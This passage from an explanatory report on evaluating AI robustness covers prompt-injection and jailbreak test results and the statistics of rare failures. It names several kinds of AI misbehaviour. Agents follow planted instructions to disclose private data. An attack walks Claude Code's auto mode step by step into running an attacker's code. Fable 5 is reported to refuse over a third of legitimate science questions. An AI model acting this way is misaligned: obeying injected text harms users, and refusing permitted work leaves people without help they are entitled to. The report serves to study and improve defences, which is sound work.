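All three show a large improvement, but they suggest very different levels of safety for Astra. The internal rate fell by a factor of 18, and Gray Swan's by a factor of about 3. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and used GPT-Red's attacks in the internal tests, so familiarity may explain part of the larger gain. Even Gray Swan's attacks came from contests earlier in the year, before Astra's release, so nobody had designed them to defeat it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such rates describe test environments and are not the probability of a breach in use.

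According to Cross, GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, resists 99.99% of direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and 97.13% of indirect injections, in which the instructions arrive in material the agent reads. The second figure, which comes from an analysis of OpenAI's system card by the blog CellCog, is the relevant one for an agent that handles email. It implies that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeed, only about a quarter fewer than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

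Another of OpenAI's tests gives a less favourable result for the same model. While browsing for a task, agents could find a simulated message board with instructions to do something improper, such as disclosing private information. Among the agents that found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of cases, GPT-6 Sol in 11% and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show how much a figure like 97% depends on the choice of scenarios.

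Results for Anthropic's models vary just as much with the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the chance of at least one success would have reached 86% after only ten attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

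In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against the new generation of models, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.6 had a rate of zero in its coding test. Opus 4.8's higher rate seems more likely to be due to stronger attacks than to a weaker model, though the tests may have differed in other ways.

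Comparing companies is harder because each chooses its own tests, as VentureBeat found when it examined safety documents from four developers. An outside benchmark, such as PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, avoids that problem. It plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, and uses automatic checks to decide whether they worked. The attacks' success rates ranged from 2.4% against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% against xAI's Grok 4.5. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2 (10.0%) and Astra (7.6%) are not clearly different, given the margins of error. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, so its figures need independent confirmation. The wide spread between models is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

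### The Auto Mode case

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual subscribers and small teams. It supported the change partly with tests it had commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models with auto mode on, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review and 19.03% without it.

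The result is more informative about the Claude models than about auto mode. Without auto mode or any other safeguard, the average success rate against the models was only 0.09% (2 of 2,160 attempts), so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and had not designed them to get past auto mode.

On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code's auto mode. Cyber Security News reports that two versions each worked in 3 of 5 runs and a third in 4 of 5, which gives the widely quoted range of 60% to 80%. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* includes Rehberger's warning that these small samples don't give a general success rate. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%.

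In Rehberger's test, the user asked an agent to summarise a web page. The site put obstacles in the agent's way, and the agent worked around them in steps that each looked reasonable, until it ran the attacker's code. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) quotes Rehberger's explanation: "An attack does not tell the model what to do." A filter for planted instructions would have found none, and a model that ranked its sources perfectly would have had no instruction to reject. On a strict definition, this was not prompt injection, although the outcome was the same. Willison (2026) adds that auto mode sometimes blocked the agent's own attempts to stop the harmful code.

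Heaton argues that both results can be honest because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed collection of attacks worked, while Rehberger looked for one that would work and measured how often it did. If testers had added Rehberger's attack as a 73rd scenario and it had succeeded in seven of ten runs, the overall rate would have been 7 in 730, or just under 1%. But an attacker who knew about that scenario would have had no reason to try the other 72. Zero successes in 720 runs also can't prove the true rate is zero, even for attacks of the kind tested.

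Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. This may help when reviews are rare, but the company's study suggests that people who approve dozens of requests stop noticing dangerous ones. Rehberger recommends running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring what it does. Isolation would have limited the files and accounts that the attacker's code could reach, though it wouldn't have prevented the agent from running that code.

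## How is resistance to misuse and unintended use tested?

Users are usually the victims when an attacker hijacks an agent, but they also use systems in ways the developers didn't intend, and their reasons matter for testing. A doctor who uses a fracture detector validated only on adults to read a child's X-ray is acting in good faith but outside the system's intended purpose. A doctor who copies its answer without looking at the X-ray is careless in a way the developers could have predicted. Someone who tries to get a chatbot to help build a weapon is misusing it deliberately. An on-screen warning may be enough for the first doctor, but the second will probably click past it, and the person who wants a weapon will look for a way around it.

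### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends. The definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, includes "the specific context and conditions of use" and is based on the provider's instructions, technical documentation and advertising. If the manual limits the fracture detector to adults but the brochure shows a child with a plaster cast, the brochure also helps define the intended purpose.

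Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. It need not involve any intent to harm. If an emergency department treats adults and children, somebody will sooner or later run the detector on a child, even if the manual says not to. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), a law firm's guide, criticises the definition for not explaining whether the provider, the deployer or a third party sets the purpose. The Act's separate definition of intended purpose largely answers this by naming the provider. It is less clear how predictable a misuse must be to count as reasonably foreseeable.

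The definitions fit general-purpose systems badly, because the Act defines such a system by its capability "to serve a variety of purposes". *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that some providers were already trying to limit their exposure by excluding high-risk uses from their acceptable-use policies. The CEE Legal Matters article of the same title gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids the use of its Copilot assistant for filtering job applications, but a customer's employee uses it to screen CVs anyway. The ban changes the stated intended purpose, but the applicants are still screened by an untested system. A provider can't test every use of a general assistant, so it makes sense to start with the ways people actually use it and the uses where errors would do the most damage.

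To test for carelessness, developers have to watch ordinary people use the product. Anthropic did this in its experiment with people approving a coding agent's commands. A developer who had tested only the agent would have assumed that the human check worked.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Honest users would often accept help, but the system first has to recognise that an input is unfamiliar. The simplest check may use the hospital's records instead of the image. If the records contain the patient's date of birth, a rule can stop the detector from reading X-rays of anyone under 18. Rules like this work well, but only for conditions that somebody anticipated and that appear in the records.

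For everything else, developers rely on statistical signals. The simplest is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top answer. In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed that neural networks tend to assign lower confidence to unfamiliar images and images they misclassify. But there are many exceptions, such as the blond men whom models misclassified with high confidence. Developers can also measure how far an input lies from the training examples, or train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but the latter fails if the models rely on the same shortcut.

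Another idea is to train a second model to estimate how probable each input is, and to reject improbable ones. But in 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that such models, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of picture they had trained on.

Testers evaluate a detector of unfamiliar inputs by mixing familiar and unfamiliar inputs and counting how many of each it flags. Their choice of unfamiliar inputs can decide the result. Almost any method can tell an adult's X-ray from a photograph of a cat. An X-ray of a 15-year-old's wrist is much harder to tell from an adult's, and a hospital is much more likely to encounter one.

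### Trading coverage for fewer errors

A system that abstains on difficult inputs makes fewer errors but answers fewer questions. The share it answers is its coverage. Suppose the fracture detector receives 1,000 X-rays, 900 of adults and 100 of children (the figures are invented):

| When the detector answers | Coverage | Errors on adults | Errors on children | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
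| Always | 100% | 45 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 7.5% |
| Confidence of at least 80% | 87% | 20 of 810 | 15 of 60 | 4.0% |
| Confidence of at least 95% | 66% | 6 of 630 | 6 of 30 | 1.8% |
| Adults only | 90% | 45 of 900 | None | 5.0% |
| Adults only, confidence of at least 80% | 81% | 20 of 810 | None | 2.5% |

If the hospital accepts an error rate of 3%, it can either require 95% confidence or combine the age check with an 80% confidence threshold. The combination is better because the detector answers for 150 more X-rays. It also protects the children, whereas at 95% confidence the detector is still wrong about a fifth of the children it answers for.

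With the combined rule, a radiologist has to read the remaining 190 X-rays, including the adults' X-rays that the detector found hardest. If the radiologist gets 10% of these wrong, that adds 19 errors to the detector's 20, for a total of 39. This is still far fewer than 75, provided that the hospital has a radiologist with time to read them. As the Thai eye clinics found, a safe refusal can still leave a patient without a same-day result.

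The right threshold for human review depends on the cost of an error. If a review costs $10 and an error costs $100, the system should act alone only when its chance of error is below 10%. If an error costs $10,000, that limit falls to 0.1%. *Safe(r) Self-Driving Labs*, a proposal for laboratories where robots run experiments, grades hazards from 0 to 3 and recommends human review of any safety prediction with low confidence. This approach works only if the confidence figures are roughly correct, which is least likely on unfamiliar inputs.

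The EU AI Act's *Recital 75* suggests fail-safe mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when it detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. Waymo set this kind of boundary when it restricted driving where flooding was likely. A diagnostic program can stop by showing no result, but a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger. Testers can cover a sensor or simulate a fault, then check whether the car reaches a safe place and how long it takes.

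Tests should also avoid rewarding language models for guessing instead of abstaining. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one guesses and gets 10 right, while the other declines to answer. The first model has an accuracy of 70% and the second only 60%, although the first gave 30 wrong answers and the second gave none. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, therefore includes a multiple-choice test with an option to decline. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge with separate scores for accuracy and hallucination rate.

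### Layers of safeguards against deliberate misuse

Training a model to abstain when it is unsure does little to stop people who set out to do harm, since their requests may be familiar and the model may know the answer. Developers instead combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence in depth. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) groups current practice into changes to the model, controls on its deployment, and evaluations before release.

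Refusal training changes the model itself by showing it many harmful requests and rewarding it for declining them. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that there is less dangerous information to extract from the model.

Classifiers work like the filters that protect agents. An input classifier can block a request before the model sees it, and an output classifier can stop a reply partway through. An attacker therefore has to find wording that gets past the input classifier, gets the model to comply and produces an answer the output classifier doesn't flag as harmful. Some developers also monitor the model's reasoning before it answers.

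Developers can monitor accounts for patterns across many conversations. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being noticed, an attacker who needs 200 attempts has a 98% chance of being noticed at least once, assuming the chances are independent. Opening new accounts makes the pattern harder to see. Developers can also restrict access by checking who their customers are. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public but reserved Claude Mythos, a version without the safeguards, for trusted organisations, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

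These layers mainly protect systems that people use through the developer's own service. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore covers only misuse of "legitimately accessed" systems. Someone who stole the model's weights could run the model without the classifiers or the monitoring.

### Success rates, hours and dollars

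The simplest measure of jailbreak resistance is the attack success rate, but testers have to decide what counts as a success, since a model may respond without refusing and still give a useless or wrong answer.

Testers also measure how long skilled people need to break the safeguards. In early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype with input and output classifiers. Nobody found the universal jailbreak they were looking for, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused many harmless questions. Anthropic then opened a version with far fewer false refusals to public testing, and a participant found a universal jailbreak within about a week.

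In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, ran covert tests of the four most used AI platforms, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The GAO randomly assigned each platform a scenario about either a mass-casualty explosive or an attack on the electricity grid. Each platform produced what the GAO called a verified, feasible attack in under 12 hours. The GAO's summary doesn't link results to named platforms, so the test can't be used to rank them. The result supports the statement in the GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse.

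The newest measure is the cost of jailbreaking a model. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, split known jailbreaks into parts, built a program to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It then estimated what an attacker with the same program would pay to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In simplified terms, if testing one candidate costs $2 and one in 50 is universal, the search will cost about $100 on average.

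### What the 2026 tests found

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of finding a working attack differs more than a hundredfold between models. In July 2026, it cost $58 to find an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, and $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

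The $14,000 is a lower limit and probably reflects how long FAR.AI searched, so it doesn't show which of the two models is stronger. The prices also apply to an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The low prices are more informative than the high one because a model that breaks for $58 is plainly weak, while one that withstood the testing may still be vulnerable to an attack FAR.AI didn't try.

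The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its public release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that the jailbreak has since been dealt with and that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. FAR.AI published its results on 29 July, so its results may well apply to the repaired version.

Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, using attacks that take either one message or a longer conversation. Its reports from November 2026 give these rates:

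| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Test results depend a lot on who is attacking. In one set of Gray Swan competition data, covering 26 models, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever broke a model. Results also varied by model in Gray Swan's late November contest, where the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

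Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines five evaluations, one of which applies common jailbreak techniques. Its harmful requests cover only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and it also includes harmless requests on the same subjects. A model's score combines how often it refuses the harmful requests and how often it answers the harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals.

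### Why the rankings may differ

Two sound tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks on two models. On model A, every attack works on 3% of harmful requests. On model B, one attack works on 90% of them and the other 999 never work. The success rate per attempt is 3% for A and 0.09% for B, so B looks safer by a measure like Gray Swan's. But only B has a universal jailbreak, so A looks safer by a measure like FAR.AI's. B is the better choice for someone worried about casual misuse, while A is better for someone worried about a determined attacker who will share or reuse a method that works.

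The GAO's and FAR.AI's tests differ in a similar way. The GAO needed one feasible plan from each platform, while FAR.AI looked for a method that would work repeatedly. The results are therefore compatible, even though Claude and ChatGPT failed the GAO's test in the spring and newer models from the same companies withstood FAR.AI's in July.

Results also depend on the choice of questions. In *ClearHarm*, Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) collected unambiguously harmful questions and found that attacks succeeded less often on them than on three older benchmarks. Tests with many borderline questions therefore tend to report higher success rates, even for the same model and attacks. FAR.AI and Gray Swan also tested different versions of Gemini. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, while Gray Swan's November report covered Gemini 4 Neon, so neither result can be assumed to hold for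 the other version.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is not yet an agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare between models, or how much stronger they should become as models grow more capable. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard made up only of defences that other developers already use, so a model that falls short of it has a problem that others have solved. Meeting the standard doesn't necessarily make a model secure.

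### Over-refusal

FAR.AI's prices and Gray Swan's break rates leave out harmless requests, so they can't be used to tell a well-protected chatbot from one that refuses every request. A chatbot that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, and no amount of money would be enough to break it.

Testers measure over-refusal with requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs such requests with similar ones that are unsafe. Comparing the responses shows whether a model refuses both because it reacts only to alarming words, or answers both because it is too compliant. The lab classes the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well.

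Claude Fable 5 shows how much refusals can lower a model's score in a particular field. The testing company Vals AI gave it graduate-level science questions and sent any it refused to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.2% under this arrangement, the second best on the test. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.6%, in 94th place. Fable 5 must therefore have refused more than a third of the questions. Yet its average over all of Vals AI's tests fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, so a buyer who saw only the average would have missed the problem.

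This doesn't show that Anthropic chose badly. Users who turn on the fallback still get an answer, though from a weaker model, and Fable 5 was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test. But a chemist and a security official could reasonably disagree about whether Fable 5's safeguards are good.

It is hard to block misuse without also blocking many harmless requests, because misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of these and 1% of the rest. It will stop 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would let through about 9,000 more harmless requests, but it might also let through more malicious ones.

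Some requests can't be classified as legitimate or harmful by their content. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark of chemistry questions where the same answer could support either legitimate research or harm. The company Scale AI developed it with input from a centre at NIST. For such questions, a better classifier can help only if the conversation contains some sign of what the user wants. Otherwise the developer has to refuse everyone, answer everyone, or find out who is asking. Trusted access for approved laboratories is an attempt at the last option.

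Combining both rates in a single score can also hide large differences between models. If a simple weighted average counted refusals of harmful requests twice as much as answers to harmless ones, a model that refused everything would score 67%, and so would one that refused 60% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones. These models would suit very different users, so a buyer needs to see the two rates separately, whatever formula the index uses.

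### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own computers without input or output classifiers or account monitoring. They can also train it further to weaken its refusals. If someone discovers a serious jailbreak, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't withdraw the old one.

Artificial Analysis takes this into account by testing commercial models through the developers' own services and running downloadable models locally without safety classifiers. This reflects what a motivated attacker would face, but the index therefore doesn't compare the models' refusal training alone. A company that offers a downloadable model to its customers behind good classifiers might do better than the model's score suggests. An attacker could also go beyond running a downloadable model without classifiers and retrain it,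 which might remove its remaining refusals.

An ordinary jailbreak test of a downloadable model therefore covers only the model as published. That is useful to a business that will run it unchanged and to anyone interested in casual misuse. To learn about determined misuse, testers must assume the refusals are gone and measure what the model can do without them. In 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this before the company released its gpt-oss models. They trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still did worse than o3, a commercial OpenAI model. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than other downloadable models. The result depends on how well the testers trained it, so someone with better methods or data might produce a more capable model from the same weights.

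Safeguards that work by keeping knowledge out of a model are harder to remove. Also in 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Another 10,000 steps of training on such text did not restore the missing knowledge, but the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Testers can express a result like this as the effort needed to break the safeguard, measured in training steps or dollars instead of prompts. This figure is only a lower limit, and it can become outdated after release, when the developer can no longer respond.

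The importance of a strong test result for a commercial model also depends on what downloadable models can do. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the security of the whole field depends heavily on its weakest capable models. Raising the cost of breaking the commercial model from $58 to $14,000 prevents very little if a free model without safeguards can give the same help, but it matters a great deal if the commercial model can do something dangerous that no free model can. A tester therefore needs to know both how hard a model is to break and what an attacker would gain by breaking it.

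## How many tests does a robustness claim need?

A few hundred random tests can show a system's average accuracy to within a few points, but a claim about its worst group or its rarest failures may need thousands. Suppose a system gets 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen cases right. Its true accuracy is probably within 2 points of that. But if one group makes up 2% of the population, only about 20 of the cases come from that group, and its measured score could easily be 13 points too high or too low.

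Random tests are even worse at finding the rare failures that attackers exploit. If a system fails on one input in 10,000, 1,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing the flaw, and these failures lower average accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

### How many cases per group?

Testers usually express uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For an accuracy of p on n cases, the standard formula is

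p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a system scores 90% on a group of 100 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 6 points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many people.

The formula is unreliable for small groups. If a system gets all 20 members of a group right, the formula gives an accuracy of 100% with a margin of error of zero, although a system with a true accuracy of 86% would also get all 20 right about one time in 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) warns against intervals calculated this way for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

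Comparing two groups takes more data. Testers typically want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. They need about 680 cases in each group to tell 90% from 85% at those levels.

False alarms add up when testers make many comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, but it needs nearly twice as much data for the same power:

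| True accuracies | Cases per group, one comparison | Cases per group, 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 60 | 110 |
| 90% and 80% | 200 | 370 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 | 1,300 |
| 90% and 88% | 3,800 | 7,300 |

A less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups that testers flag. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to identify badly served groups. The procedure works only if the underlying statistical test is sound. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), two of the four tests combined with it produced far too many false alarms at the group sizes tried.

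Worst-group accuracy can also be low by chance alone, just as accuracy on the worst of many wordings can. If a system is right 90% of the time for each of 20 groups, and testers test it on 100 people from each, the lowest score will typically be about 84%. Testers can check for this by testing the lowest-scoring group again on new cases.

A test that finds no problem can be just as misleading. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an auditing procedure on artificial patient records with known gaps between groups. How often a gap reached statistical significance depended less on its size alone than on how it compared with the smallest gap the data could reveal. They also point out that only sick patients count towards a group's sensitivity, so if 5% of a group have the disease, finding 680 sick people takes 13,600 patients.

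If a group is very small, a system's failure on every member may prove nothing. If a lender rejects half of all applicants, and all four from one group, those four rejections would occur by chance one time in 16, which is above the usual 5% limit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a way to calculate this limit for groups of any size.

### Borrowing data from related groups

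Testers often leave out very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). The paper proposes estimating performance for all the groups together, so that each group's estimate draws on data from the others. It reports reliable results for groups with fewer than 25 cases.

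Suppose a system averages 90% accuracy over a set of related groups, and each group's true accuracy typically differs from that average by 3 points. In one group, the system gets 19 of 25 cases right, or 76%. A score based on 25 cases is typically off by about 6 points, so the best weight for the group's own score is 3²/(3² + 6²), or 20%. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 76% + 0.8 × 90%, or about 87%, and its typical error is less than half that of the group's score alone.

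This works only if the groups are similar. If the system is right for just 76% of this group, the combined estimate hides the failure the testers were looking for. *SureMap* (2024) notes that in the extreme case, giving every group the overall average is much less noisy but biased unless all groups have the same true accuracy. For a worst-group claim, testers should report the group's own result and its interval beside any pooled estimate. If the two are far apart, they need more data from that group.

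### What zero failures can show

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so testers who see no failures in n tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026) gives the exact number of tests without a failure needed as 29 for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

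Medical researchers apply the rule to side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found none to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to tests of attacks. The 720 runs without a successful attack on each Claude model with auto mode put the success rate at no more than about 0.4%, but only for attacks like those in the test, and Rehberger's attack was different.

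Even the 0.4% limit assumes that the runs were independent. If the ten runs of each scenario just repeated one another, there were effectively only 72 tests, and the limit is about 4%.

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran coding agents' solutions under restrictions to see whether any would lose its original verdict, and none did. Among the solutions that the restrictions could have affected, the upper limit on the share that would lose their verdict was 4.95% if all of them were independent. However, they came from only 25 tasks, and the upper limit on the share of tasks affected was 11.29%. When 13 cases that could not be evaluated were counted as failures, the limit on solutions rose to 27%. Testers who report zero failures should therefore also report how many runs they excluded.

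### Tests that resemble one another

An average score is also less certain when the test questions are similar. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small language model on school maths problems built from templates, each of which produces many versions of a problem. The standard deviation of the score between random draws was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

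The standard correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of problems per source and ρ measures how alike problems from the same source are, from 0 to 1. Here ρ was about 0.74, so with ten problems per template the variance is 7.7 times as large, and 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. In a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was typically below 0.04, so concentrating the tasks on a few projects did much less damage.

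Testers can't reliably estimate ρ from a test with only a few sources. When all 40 programming tasks came from one project, estimating uncertainty by resampling whole projects produced intervals that never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample. Qiu got much better intervals by taking ρ from earlier results on other problems or systems.

### How much a test can change a belief

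Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test that finds no harmful answers should shift someone's opinion. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to 0.5%. After 520 prompts with no harmful answers, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are ten times lower, 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 44%.

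Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with fewer tests. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, a team would break 90% of weak systems but only 10% of strong ones. A single failed campaign by that team multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. With ordinary prompts, the same increase would take about 4,400 clean results if the candidate failure rates were 0.1% and 0.05%. A team that breaks nearly everything it attacks provides little evidence when it succeeds, because it would have broken a strong system too.

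### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. Gray Swan reported a success rate of 1.4% per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and assuming they are can overstate or understate the risk. Suppose the 1.4% is an average over requests, 2% of which succeed on 70% of attempts while the rest never succeed. An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen request then has only a 2% chance of ever getting an answer, but one who tries 100 different requests once each again has a 76% chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better, while a developer who closes accounts after a few suspicious attempts lowers the attacker's chances.

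Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for the differences between requests. They try each harmful request n times, estimate how widely the success rates vary, and predict the share of requests that will succeed within a larger number of attempts, N:

share within N ≈ 1 − (1 − share within n) × (n/N)^α

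The number α comes from the estimated spread, and it is small when many requests almost never succeed. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 80% should succeed within 1,000. Predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by 1 to 2 points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

They also found that the attack that works better on a single attempt may not work better over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text started behind a more sophisticated one but overtook it by the 15th attempt. A developer who ranks attacks by single attempts can therefore misjudge which one to worry about.

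### Forecasting rare failures

Ordinary use also involves a very large number of attempts. The expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure rate, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day. Ruling out that rate by direct testing would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

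Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from much smaller tests. They estimate the probability that each query will produce a bad answer, rather than recording whether it does. This probability may be tiny but is seldom exactly zero. They then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 100,000 will have a chance of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. The actual method fits this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

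Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk over 90,000 queries, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether a problem needs attention, but too rough to show that a system meets a strict limit. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, not of harmful help in general. The method also relies on future queries resembling the test queries and on attackers not adapting.

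*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first of these weaknesses by estimating the probability of any harmful answer. The method samples from a copy of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. It needs a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as sampling from the original model, but it requires access to the model's weights.

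Testing each request only once can miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Part of that rise could come from errors by the program that judged the answers. If it wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag 63% of safe requests at least once in 10,000 tries.

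Rewording a request without trying to deceive the model could also change the risk, which went from about one in a million to 19% for one request to Phi-4. Angell and colleagues could still forecast the highest risk in a large set of reworded requests from a sample of them. However, they appear to have split the set at random, which would put versions of the same request in both parts and make forecasting easier. Qiu found this kind of overlap in an early version of the maths study and redid the analysis.

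Forecasts also depend on which queries testers expect. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts. A forecast based on office workers' queries may be far too low for other users, even if the calculation is perfect.

### Does the average represent the benchmark?

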